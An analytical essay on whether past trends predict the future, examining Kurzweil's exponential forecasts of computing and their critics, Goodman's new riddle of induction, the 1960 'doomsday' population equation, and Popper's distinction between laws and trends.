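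Two forecasters who disagree about a trend need to follow Norton's chain only as far as the first fact they both accept, such as how cells divide or how much food is in the flask. They can then argue about what follows from it. Someone who doubts all induction can't do this, because her only grounds for expecting the cells to keep dividing are that they have done so before.

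## Kurzweil against the straight line

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil thinks he has a reason to expect exponential progress in technology, much as someone who knows how cells divide has a reason to expect exponential growth in a flask. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argues that most long-range forecasts of technology are far too low because forecasters assume that progress will continue at its recent rate. Kurzweil called this the "intuitive linear" view and wanted to replace it with a "historical exponential" view, in which the rate itself keeps rising. "The future is not like the present," he wrote, and he based his own forecasts on a curve fitted to a century of data.

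Kurzweil thought that people mistakenly take the linear view because a short piece of an exponential curve looks almost straight. A Nobel laureate on a panel had dismissed fears of self-replicating nanoscale machines by saying that nobody would see them for a hundred years. Kurzweil accepted that estimate as reasonable at the then-current rate of progress. But he said the rate doubles every decade, so that much progress would take only 25 calendar years. By the same reasoning, the twenty-first century would produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

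These figures depend on how one counts progress within each decade. If one counts each decade at its final rate, the first brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the first half of the third another 40, for a total of 100 years of progress in 25 calendar years. The whole century then brings 20,460 years of progress. If the rate rises smoothly, 100 years of progress takes about 30 calendar years, and the century brings about 14,800.

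Kurzweil still used the past as a guide to the future. In *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a talk for the Long Now Foundation, he said that people who want to picture the next ten years usually study the last ten, and should study the last twenty instead. By his own numbers, even twenty years is too short. If the rate of change doubles every decade, the next decade will bring twice as much change as the last one, but the last two together brought only one and a half times as much. It would take the change from all past decades combined to match the next one.

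### The record and the mechanism

Nobody has measured "years of progress", so Kurzweil plotted calculations per second per $1,000, in constant dollars, for 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards on his logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time would have produced a straight line. By his reckoning, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He called this a double exponential, meaning that the growth rate also grows exponentially.

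Kurzweil doubts the plain exponential as well as the straight line. The curve he fitted has a doubling time of about four years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000, and the doubling time keeps shrinking after that. The curve gives about 10^16 calculations per second for $1,000 in 2023 and about 10^26 in 2049. If the doubling time stayed at its 2000 value, the 2023 figure would be about an eighth as large, and the 2049 figure less than a thirty-thousandth as large.

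He explained the pattern by feedback. Engineers use each generation of technology to build the next, for example when they design new computers on existing ones, so better tools lead to faster improvement. His simplest model has two variables, computing power per dollar (V) and knowledge of how to build computers (W). Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to power:

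V = C1 × W

dW/dt = C2 × V = C1 × C2 × W

This is the equation for the bacteria again, with knowledge in place of cells, so W and V both grow exponentially. To get the upward bend, Kurzweil added that spending on computing also grows exponentially, and that knowledge grows in proportion to spending times V. The factor that multiplies W then rises exponentially, which does yield a double exponential. (The solution he printed has the square of time in its exponent and grows more slowly than that.)

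Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide. He expected computing to keep growing anyway, because his chart of that growth starts long before the chip. He counted five paradigms, or basic methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Whenever one ran out of room for improvement, another took over, and he thought three-dimensional circuits would be next.

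### Straight lines on logarithmic paper

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that Kurzweil criticizes people for extending straight lines but "does the very same thing on logarithmic paper".

The charge of special pleading against Kurzweil is partly right, because a forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale also assumes that a past trend will continue. But a straight line on ordinary paper means that the yearly increase stays the same, while on logarithmic paper it means that the yearly percentage increase does. Both can't be true of a growing quantity. Anyone who expects the future to resemble the past therefore has to say in which respect, and Kurzweil's choice differs from that of the people he criticizes.

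Goodman made this the centre of his new riddle of induction in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Hume had asked why unobserved cases should resemble observed ones. Goodman replied that the two can't be alike in every respect, and that Hume had not said which respects count. As an example he invented the colour word "grue". With 2030 as the cutoff, an object is grue if someone examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions perfectly. We expect the emeralds first examined after 2030 to be green if we project "green", and blue if we project "grue", though no emerald has to change colour in either case.

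Goodman argued that we can't disqualify "grue" just because its definition mentions a date. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue and examined before 2030, or green and not examined before then. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" could define "green" as "examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen", so for that person "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date. The two kinds of graph paper are related in a similar way, since a rising line that is straight on one is curved on the other, and geometry gives no reason to choose one kind over the other.

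The series 1, 2, 4 shows how much depends on the choice.

| What stays the same | Next term | Tenth term |
|---|---|---|
| The level (4) | 4 | 4 |
| The latest increment (2) | 6 | 18 |
| The growth of the increment (one more each time) | 7 | 46 |
| The percentage (100% each time) | 8 | 512 |

The constant level and the constant increment describe only the end of this record, because neither held from the start. The other two patterns, doubling and an increment that grows by one each time, fit all three numbers exactly. The growing increment produces the quadratic n²/2 − n/2 + 1, which predicts 7 for the next term, while doubling predicts 8. By the tenth term, the doubling forecast is about eleven times as large.

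So a forecaster can reject the constant level and the constant increment and project the constant percentage without contradicting himself. He would misstate his view by saying that past trends do not predict the future, since he is relying on one past pattern over others. He also needs to give his audience a reason to think the percentage is projectible, Goodman's term for a feature of past cases that we may reasonably expect to continue in new ones.

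Goodman's answer was to look at the history of our predictions. We first discard every hypothesis that the evidence contradicts. If the remaining ones conflict, we prefer the one whose terms are better "entrenched", meaning that people have used them more often in past predictions. People have often used "green" to predict the colour of things they hadn't seen, and have never used "grue", so we should expect unseen emeralds to be green.

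This rule excludes a curve that doubles until year 12 and then stays constant, because nobody habitually projects such curves. It is less helpful in Kurzweil's dispute, because people habitually project both constant percentages and constant increments. Bankers have done the first for centuries, and anyone who estimates an arrival time from a car's speed does the second. If Kurzweil is right that almost everybody intuitively extends the current rate, entrenchment may even favour the linear view he rejects. But entrenchment can favour a view only where the evidence hasn't already contradicted it, and the evidence from computing has contradicted the linear view. By Kurzweil's figures, it took ninety years to reach the first million instructions per second per $1,000, and by 2001 the industry was adding another million every day.

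A common objection to Goodman is that entrenchment is a fact about how people speak, which does not affect the color of emeralds. A community that had always made its predictions with "grue" could use the same rule to defend its belief in blue emeralds. Goodman would not have been troubled, because he thought rules of inference need no justification beyond their agreement with the inferences we accept. But a company deciding whether to build a factory wants to know whether the quantity it is forecasting will keep growing, and it can learn that only from facts about the quantity. Kurzweil's feedback argument helps here if knowledge grows in the way he assumed.

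### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed this in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They called the law of accelerating returns a claim about how past rates of progress can predict the future rate, not a physical law, and added that laws like it "will work until they don't". The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes both sides.

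Taken literally, this remark applies to every forecast from experience, including the forecast that bread will nourish us, and it gives no date for the failure. Allen and Greaves also had a more specific objection, which the research group AI Impacts outlines in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. To get the software, researchers would have to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Science would have to accelerate massively to reach a detailed understanding by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

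Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" to slow science instead. They wrote that as researchers go deeper into a natural system, "we typically find that we require more and more specialized knowledge", so understanding the brain gets harder as people learn more about it. *The Complexity Brake*, a post on the economist Arnold Kling's blog, quotes the passage.

The brake is also a generalisation from experience, as the words "we typically find" show. The reasoning is that future research will get harder as it goes deeper because earlier research did. Kling extends the idea to cancer and macroeconomics in the same way. If Kurzweil's law is worthless merely because it forecasts the future from the past, then so is the brake. People can also disagree about which feature of the history of science to project. One commenter under Kling's post said that the world looked hopelessly complex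 until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there.

Allen and Greaves did have a reason to expect the brake in this case. A computer contains billions of identical transistors, but evolution has refined each structure in the brain separately, so what researchers learn about one part may not apply to the next. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil complained that Allen had cited only his 2001 essay and not the arguments of his later book. He thought that the brain's structures could not all be unique. A brain in which every circuit was unique would need hundreds of trillions of bytes of design information, but the genome holds only tens of millions, so most of the brain has to consist of repeated patterns. This is a good argument that not every circuit is unique, but a small amount of design information can still produce something very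 hard to understand, and Kurzweil admitted that translating a genome into a brain is not straightforward.

He also pointed out that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. This matters more to the forecast, because it suggests that slower progress in neuroscience need not slow AI. The main advances in AI since 2011 have also come without such insight.

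Kurzweil's model can be adapted to show what the two sides disagree about. He assumed that knowledge grows in proportion to the knowledge already there. If each new piece is harder to find than the last, knowledge grows more slowly than that, which we can represent with an exponent *p* below 1:

dW/dt = k × W^p

With p = 1 this is Kurzweil's equation, and the solution is exponential. With p = 1/2 the solution is the quadratic (√W0 + kt/2)². If knowledge starts at 1, and k is set so that knowledge doubles every year when p = 1, then after ten years it reaches 1,024 for p = 1, about 194 for p = 0.9, and about 20 for p = 1/2. The numbers 1, 2, 4 fit both doubling and a quadratic, and in this model which one knowledge follows depends on how much existing knowledge helps people find more.

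Kurzweil did not measure *p*. He called his model conservative because independent innovations multiply each other's effects, but this concerns what engineers can do with an innovation, not how hard the next one is to find. His record of 49 machines doesn't establish *p* either. If spending grows exponentially, as he said it did, knowledge can grow exponentially even with p = 1/2, because the growing effort offsets the growing difficulty. Growth would then fall below exponential once spending stopped keeping up. Kurzweil therefore has a reason to prefer the exponential to the straight line, but it supports expecting the exponential to continue only if *p* is close to 1 or spending keeps rising.

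### Unpredictable projects and predictable totals

Kurzweil also defended the word "law". He replied to Allen that many scientific laws describe the combined result of a large number of small events. Nobody can say where a particular gas molecule will be, but the properties of the gas as a whole are highly predictable. Similarly, he argued, individual technology projects are unpredictable, but overall measures such as computing power per dollar follow a very regular path. He said Allen had confused a single paradigm with this longer path. For example, engineers made vacuum tubes smaller until they could go no further, and the pressure to find a replacement grew as they neared that limit.

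The comparison with a gas works only if the errors are independent. If a hundred projects each independently miss their targets by about 50%, their average misses by about 5%. But if half the variance comes from a shared cause, such as a cut in research budgets, the average misses by about 35%, and adding more projects hardly helps. Predictability also doesn't imply exponential growth. A drop of ink spreads predictably through still water, but the width of the patch grows with the square root of time.

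On new paradigms, the blogger who quoted the exchange suspected Kurzweil of believing that people will solve all future problems because they have solved difficult ones in the past, but admitted that this might be unfair. A more modest version of the argument is that computing has outgrown four paradigms and found a successor each time. Laplace's rule of succession then gives an 83% probability that the next transition will succeed, and a 71% probability that the next two will. These odds are good, but far less certain than a law of nature. They are also probably too high, because Kurzweil chose computing as his main example after it had already grown for a century, and a technology that had reached its limit without a successor would not have illustrated accelerating returns well.

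### Chosen milestones

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had raised this worry before the 2001 essay appeared, after seeing Kurzweil present his curves in Atlanta. In *Postscript Re*, Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was "stacking the deck by choosing points that fit the curves he wants to find". A pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue through Apollo and the space shuttle to the then-recent failures of Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration would wind down. Lanier thought this extrapolation was meaningless and that Kurzweil's were essentially similar. He added a curve of his own, from 1776 through the American Civil War and women's suffrage to the civil rights struggle and the movements that followed it. These events get closer together over time, and they seemed to Lanier as a child to be heading for a moral singularity in about 1969.

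The choice of points matters more for progress in general than for computing power, because only computing power has a unit. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used lists of turning points in the history of the universe and of humanity to represent general progress, and claimed support from 15 independent sources. Modis, who had collected the lists, disputed that they were independent. One list consisted of Modis's own guesses, he had supplied the dates for another, and the fifteenth was an average of 13 of the others.

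Even 15 independent lists could share a bias. People know recent history in more detail, so their lists of important events tend to get sparser further back. Suppose someone picks events that happened 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years ago. The gaps between events halve repeatedly towards the present, but a historian who made a list with the same spacing in 1900 would have found the same acceleration, peaking in 1900.

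Modis also used the milestones to make forecasts. He assumed that all of them were equally important and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it adds times the time until the next one. A shorter gap therefore means more added complexity. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) compares two ways of extending the pattern in a list of 28 milestones that starts at the Big Bang. An exponential put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. A bell-shaped curve, which is the growth rate of a logistic curve, put the next two in 2033 and 2078. By his count, no milestone had occurred since the 1990s, and he concluded that complexity was about to decline.

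Two years later, Modis (2026) drew up a new list of 14 milestones in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*. The last milestone is AI, together with big data and social media, which he dates to 2023. That is fourteen years after the first date the exponential predicted and ten years before the first date the bell curve predicted. The comparison is rough because the two lists differ, but this one added milestone makes both earlier forecasts look wrong. Modis still expects a slowdown, and says the method is only approximate.

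### How the dated forecasts stand

Kurzweil's forecasts of computing power are a better test because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as a turning point. In 2001 he estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. According to the newsletter essay *Halfway to the Singularity*, Kurzweil's own data later fell two orders of magnitude short of a forecast of about 10^16.

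If the figure for the early 2020s was near 10^14, it had doubled about every 18 months from the value on Kurzweil's curve for 2000. Growth would then have slowed after 2000, although he expected it to speed up. On that estimate, his double exponential was about 100 times too high, a plain exponential with the doubling time of 2000 was about 14 times too high, and a straight line that repeated the increase of 2000 every year was several thousand times too low. On this evidence, Kurzweil was right to reject the straight line but wrong about the acceleration. Some of the shortfall may arise because his projections switched to counting neural-network calculations, which he thought would be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional ones.

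The gap could become much larger by 2045, when the 2001 curve gives more than 10^24. *Halfway to the Singularity* makes its own forecast for that year, with a likely level of 10^15 to 10^16 and 10^19 at most. According to the same essay, Kurzweil's recent sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, still relies on exponential growth in computing per dollar but makes no numerical predictions about it.

His best-known forecasts concern what this computing power will lead to. In 2001 he described the Singularity as a "rupture in the fabric of human history". That sounds like a point beyond which no trend can be trusted, but the same essay includes forecasts for 2049 and 2059. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, explained that he was comparing the Singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, which is difficult but not impossible to see past. On his view, the Singularity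 breaks the continuity of human life, while computing keeps growing as before.

Lanier gave an example of such a forecast failing even though the trend continued. In 1966 *Time* predicted that by 2000 automation would free Americans from having to work for a living, and that everyone would receive a comfortable income in the post. Productivity continued to rise exponentially, as Lanier noted, but people kept working. Kurzweil accepted part of this point in 2001, when he wrote that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence.

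As of October 2026, the dates of Kurzweil's two main predictions have not arrived. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has often predicted that AI will match people at every human activity by 2029, and he expects people to become a billion times more intelligent by 2045 by merging with AI. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* describes the 2029 prediction as a claim that an AI will be able to pass as human, and Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on it with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. An AI could pass as human in conversation but still be unable to do many things people can, so Kurzweil could win the bet and be wrong about the broader claim.

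## The 1960 calculation of infinite population on 13 November 2026

Long before Kurzweil's growth curve, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated in *Doomsday* that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 "if it grows as it has grown" over the previous two thousand years. That date has now passed. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were his students. *Science* published their article eight years before the biologist Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*.

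People still disagree about whether the 1960 calculation was meant as a forecast, a warning or a joke. This matters to the charge that it undermines itself, because someone who extends a trend without expecting it to continue isn't relying on the past to predict the future.

### A growth rate that rises with the population

The authors started from births and deaths. If N people have births at a rate γ per person per year, and deaths at a rate θ, the population grows by

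dN/dt = (γ − θ)N = aN

When *a* is constant, the equation gives exponential growth, as in bacteria with plenty of food. Crowding usually lowers *a*, because animals compete for food and are easier for predators to find. If *a* falls in a straight line as N rises, the result is a logistic curve. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" agrees that this curve fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

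They suggested that people might be different because they communicate. Animals that can't communicate compete with one another, but people can form coalitions, until the whole species acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may also be a more effective one. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with the population:

a = a0 × N^(1/k)

If k is 1, twice as many people means twice the growth rate. Putting this into the first equation and integrating gives

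N^(−1/k) = (a0/k) × (t0 − t)

With k = 1 the left-hand side is 1/N, so one divided by the population falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the date t0. At that date the population is infinite. If τ is the time left, t0 − t, and K stands for (k/a0)^k, the formula becomes

N = K / τ^k

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. To test it, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to their own day, and found the best-fitting values by least squares. They got t0 = 2026.87 ± 5.5 years, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10^11 and k = 0.990 ± 0.009, with a root mean square deviation of about 7%. Because k is almost 1, dividing 179 billion by the number of years left until t0 gives a rough population for any earlier year.

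The fraction 0.87 falls in the middle of November, but the margin was five and a half years either way, too wide to determine the day. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

### Why this is not exponential growth

UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) describes the model as exponential, and Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026) describes the population as growing exponentially to infinity. But an exponential is finite at every date, and so is Kurzweil's double exponential, even though its doubling time shrinks. The 1960 model is a hyperbola, whose doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit in before the predicted date.

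To derive it, suppose that τ years are left now and τ′ years will be left when the population has doubled. Then K/τ′^k = 2K/τ^k, so τ′ = τ × 2^(−1/k), and the doubling takes

τ − τ′ = (1 − 2^(−1/k)) × τ

With k = 0.990, the factor in front of τ is 0.503, so the population always doubles in about half the time left. The article gives this factor as 0.445, which doesn't follow from its own equation. By the formula, a doubling that started in the year 1 would take about 1,020 years, and one that started in 1960 would take about 34. The next two would take 17 and about 8 years.

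Press accounts call this growth exponential, which obscures how much the formula's forecast differs from an exponential one. The formula's growth rate is k/τ, which was about 1.5% a year in 1960. If the population had kept growing at that rate from the formula's 1960 value of 2.8 billion, it would have reached 7.5 billion in November 2026. *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) gives the UN's estimate for 2026 as about 8.3 billion, so a plain exponential would have come within about 10% of that estimate. This would have been partly luck, since actual growth averaged about 1.9% a year until 1987 and then slowed. An exponential at 1.9% gives 10.6 billion, which is too high but not absurd.

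### How far the curve had to reach

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" describes its extrapolation as going only 4% beyond the last observation, because the years from 1958 to 2027 are a small addition to two thousand years of data. But over those years, the population on the curve rises from about 3 billion to infinity.

The chart in the 1960 paper also makes the distance from the record to the date look longer. It plots the logarithm of the population against the logarithm of τ, the number of years left before the date, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line. On that scale the record runs from about 2,027 years left to about 69, a factor of 29. Reaching one year left takes another factor of 69, so the line has to more than double in length. The date itself is infinitely far along the axis.

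As evidence of reliability, the authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used the formula with the population data of his time to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about ten years. But Napoleon's margin was about 14% of the time then remaining and the authors' was about 15%, so in a century and a half the forecast had not improved relative to the time remaining. The calculation also assumes that the three rulers already had the formula, which the authors chose after seeing all 24 estimates. None of this would count in a contest like Schurz's, which considers only predictions made before the event.

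In 2025, the physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the analysis in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population growth was exponential at first, with a doubling time of about 1,440 years, then somewhat faster than exponential, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. His hyperbola reaches infinity in 2030, close to the 1960 result, so the 1960 calculation described the recent pattern well. But if he is right, that pattern was about 260 years old in 1960, not two thousand. Yakovenko attributes it to the Industrial Revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels, a different mechanism from the ancient human habit of forming coalitions.

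Javier Birchenall, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, made a related criticism in *Science* in 2026. According to *Nautilus*, he thinks the mathematics was sound but the authors wrongly assumed that the demographic conditions of their time would last. He argues that someone in 200 BCE who extended Neolithic trends would have expected the world to reach today's population by the year 1000.

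The authors did accept that their formula stops applying in the distant past. Run backwards, it puts a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age that astronomers then gave the universe. They explained that the assumption about communication loses its meaning that far back. This is a good reason to stop using the formula there, and they could have asked whether the assumption also loses its meaning in the future.

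"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" states that keeping the population constant would mean cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Deaths must therefore have been about half as common as births. Even if people had stopped dying, the growth rate could only have doubled without a rise in the birth rate. The paper's formula has the growth rate doubling by about 1993, halfway between 1960 and the predicted date. After that, even with no deaths, the birth rate would have had to rise above its 1960 level and keep rising. The population would have had to double in the nine months from May 2025, which would require every woman and girl alive to have twins and nobody to die.

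### What an absurd result proves

A conditional projection is a statement of what will happen if a trend continues, without the claim that it will. Even someone who denies that past patterns are evidence can make one, because "if the population follows this formula, it will be infinite at t0" is a piece of mathematics. A reductio ad absurdum uses such a result to reject the assumption that led to it:

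1. If the population keeps growing as it has, it will be infinite in November 2026.
2. The population can't be infinite.
3. Therefore it will not keep growing as it has.

This argument is valid and doesn't undermine itself, because it never treats past growth as a reason to expect more growth. Pielke reads the article this way, stressing that it states its result as a conditional. He says that in this sense it demonstrated that the trend could not continue for another century.

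A person who doubts all induction can still reject the infinite population, because it is impossible whatever happens in the world, but can't take the argument much further. The formula also gives 26.6 billion people for 2020, which is a finite number. Ruling it out requires facts about food, births and deaths, which people know only from experience.

The defence also leaves the forecaster without a forecast. She can conclude from the three lines above that something must change, but not what or when. The change could be a famine, a war, a tax on large families or a preference for small ones, and it could come in 1961 or in 2020. At best the argument gives a latest possible date, such as the one for universal twins, and the growth rate peaked about sixty years before that. If the projected level is surprising but not impossible, as with most forecasts of computing power, there is no reductio,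 and the conditional projection gives no reason to expect the trend either to fail or to hold.

Von Foerster and colleagues made some of their predictions without conditions. On food, they sided with optimists, who expected technology to keep feeding everybody, against pessimists, who expected it to fall behind. Population counts had stayed close to their curve through several technological revolutions, so they inferred that people had always developed adequate technology. They concluded "with considerable confidence" that this principle, which had held for over 100 generations, would hold for at least three more. This led to their best-known line, that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve to death but "will be squeezed to death".

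That is an ordinary, unconditional induction. Laplace's rule seems to support it, since 100 successes in 100 trials give a 97% probability that the next three will also succeed. But the rule treats all generations as alike. At about 20 years each, three more would end around 2020, when the formula gives 26.6 billion people to feed, about nine times as many as the technology of 1960 was feeding. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) credits von Foerster with correctly assuming that human ingenuity would keep the world mostly fed. It did so for 8.3 billion people, which is much easier than what the authors were confident it would do.

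### Projection, forecast or joke

On 24 March 1961, *Science* printed letters from several correspondents, including Robertson, Bond and colleagues in *Doomsday* (1961), together with the authors' reply. Mathematicians and demographers called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), adapted from an article by the historian Alan MacEachern. The authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions.

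They published a further reply in April 1962, which Umpleby lists in *Papers on World Population* as "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". In demography, a projection works out the consequences of stated assumptions, and a forecast adds the claim that those assumptions will hold. Official agencies usually call their figures projections, which leaves the responsibility with anyone who uses them as forecasts. The critics' complaint, "manifestly absurd", is a serious objection to a forecast of infinite population, but a projection used as a reductio ad absurdum needs an absurd result.

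Readers soon dropped the condition. Keay (1961), in *Future Of The Human Race*, told readers of a Christchurch newspaper that there would be standing room only before very long, "according to a forecast" in a recent scientific paper. SciTechDaily reports that textbooks on genetics, ecology and demography cited the equation into the 1980s, usually at face value. In 1963 a witness from the chemical industry prominently cited the article when he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the approaching population explosion made pesticides necessary. His argument depended on that growth actually happening, so the article could not support it if read as a reductio.

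It is harder to tell whether von Foerster believed in his date. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) told its readers at once that he did not, and that he was using the equation to draw attention to the dangers of accelerating growth. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found no final answer. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he never publicly admitted that the article was a trick. The papers show that he and his coauthors first planned to have humanity "choke" to death, and that he alone wrote the replies to the letters. He once sent *Science* a withering rebuttal to a letter he thought was hostile, learned at the last moment that it was a joke, and hurried to revise his reply.

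### What the population did

Pielke cites UN figures of 3 billion people in 1960 and more than 5 billion by 1987. Dotyk's Czech article *Slavný vědec před 60 lety stanovil konec lidstva na rok 2026* reports UN figures of one billion people added since 2010 and two billion since 1998. Subtracting these from the 8 billion of 2022 gives 7 billion in 2010 and 6 billion in 1998. Each growth rate in the table is the yearly average since the row above.

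| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3 | | |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1998 | 6.4 | 6 | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7 | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 2022 | 37.3 | 8 | 10.8% | 1.1% |

For about thirty years the formula's figures were slightly too low. It gives 5.0 billion for 1990, a level the world had already passed. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the date, while according to SciTechDaily it fell behind from around 1993. The two curves cross at about that time, so the accounts hardly disagree. The formula gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when the actual population was a little over 6 billion, and 26.6 billion for 2020, when it was a little under 8 billion. For the start of 2026 it gives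 about 205 billion.

Until the 1990s, official projections were no better than the hyperbola. Birchenall, quoted in Nautilus, writes that the hyperbola "consistently outperformed conventional demographic projections", which kept underestimating growth in the 1960s and 1970s. When Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science* in 1987, someone who judged methods by their record had a good reason to prefer the hyperbola.

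By then its main assumption had been false for about twenty years. The formula needs the growth rate to rise every year, but the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Popular Science* that the rate reached its all-time peak in the early 1960s. *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026* reports, in Slovenian, Cohen's view that von Foerster's picture was right just as it stopped being right, and that nobody could have known this at the time.

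Population totals hid the formula's failure because they add up many years of growth. From 1960 to 1987, the formula and the actual population both grew by an average of 1.9% a year. But the formula's growth rate rose from 1.5% to 2.5%, while the actual rate started above 1.5% and declined. The forecast would have looked accurate to anyone who checked only the total, though checking the growth rate could have exposed the problem decades earlier.

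Origo attributes the population growth to medicine, hygiene and better food, which allowed more children to survive, and not simply to parents having more babies. Growth then slowed because families had fewer children as fewer died, especially where contraception and city life spread. Pielke also mentions rising incomes and schooling. According to SciTechDaily, the birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is about the cut that the 1960 paper recommended. The paper's proposals for achieving it included legislation and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Some governments later used force. Pielke cites India's sterilisations in the 1970s and China's one-child policy as programmes that did enormous harm to people, but he attributes the worldwide fall to families' choices.

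Longer lives have kept the population growing, and forecasters still disagree about when it will peak. The UN projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in 2084. Yakovenko fits a new curve to the same slowdown, and his curve puts the peak in 2030. He finds that 1/N, where N is the population, had been falling towards zero in a straight line but has been bending away from that line this century. The UN's figures for 2022 and 2026 imply growth of about 1% a year, so growth would have to end rather quickly for him to be right.

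Birchenall ended his essay with his own doomsday prediction. He applied Japan's population loss of 0.77% a year to the whole world and announced that the planet would be empty on Tuesday 5 May 3108, although at that constant rate about two million people would still be alive that day. He obviously doesn't believe the prediction, and the joke depends on readers seeing that someone can extend a trend to make fun of the practice.

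In a reply titled *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) says he had discussed the 1960 article with von Foerster. He remembers it as a tongue-in-cheek argument that humanity should limit its own numbers before finite resources did so. He thinks the larger point was that induction from past data will fail to predict complex systems, because they adapt and regulate themselves. On this reading, von Foerster could extend a past trend without contradicting his doubts about such trends, because he was trying to discredit the forecast it produced.

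The calculation shows only that one curve could not continue, which is a narrower conclusion than Rocha's. A plain exponential drawn from the same 1960 values would have predicted later population rather well. Rocha's reading also conflicts with the passage about food. If past data can't predict a species that adapts, then 100 generations of adequate technology give no grounds for "considerable confidence" about the next three. The authors could have avoided this conflict with a second conditional argument, granting the optimists their technology and showing that growth would still have to stop.

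## Popper's laws and trends, and the comparison with climate

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher of science Karl Popper justified his distrust of trends in human affairs by distinguishing trends from laws. A law holds everywhere and always, whereas a trend occurs in one place over one period and lasts only as long as the conditions that produced it. Someone who accepts this distinction can doubt that past trends will continue and still trust past evidence for laws, so the doubt doesn't extend to most of science.

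Popper illustrated the distinction with a thread, in a passage that Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints. Threads of a certain kind break under any weight above one pound, and somebody hangs two pounds on one of them. The first statement is a law, the second is what Popper called an initial condition, and both are needed to conclude that the thread will break. A trend also depends on both, but people tend to forget the conditions. Popper's example was Karl Marx's trend towards the accumulation of means of production, such as factories and machines. He wrote that we should hardly expect it to persist in a rapidly decreasing population.

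Popper accepted that some trends have good explanations, but an explained trend can still end when the conditions it depends on change. Those conditions may themselves be trends. For example, the growth in computing power that Kurzweil described depended partly on growth in spending.

Popper used "historicism" to mean the belief that social scientists can discover laws or trends of history and use them to predict its course. He complained that historicists scold other people for failing to imagine change, yet can't imagine that their own favourite trend might end. The charge against Kurzweil is very similar, and Perone, in *The same old historicism, now on AI* (2017), used Popper to argue against Kurzweil's exponential "laws". Perone disputed only the laws' scientific status, and thought many of the predictions had come close to what happened.

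Popper's point doesn't show that a given trend is about to stop. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, argued that trend forecasts are unreliable because even someone who knows some of a trend's conditions can't be sure of having considered them all. But the same ignorance affects anyone who predicts that the trend will end by a certain date.

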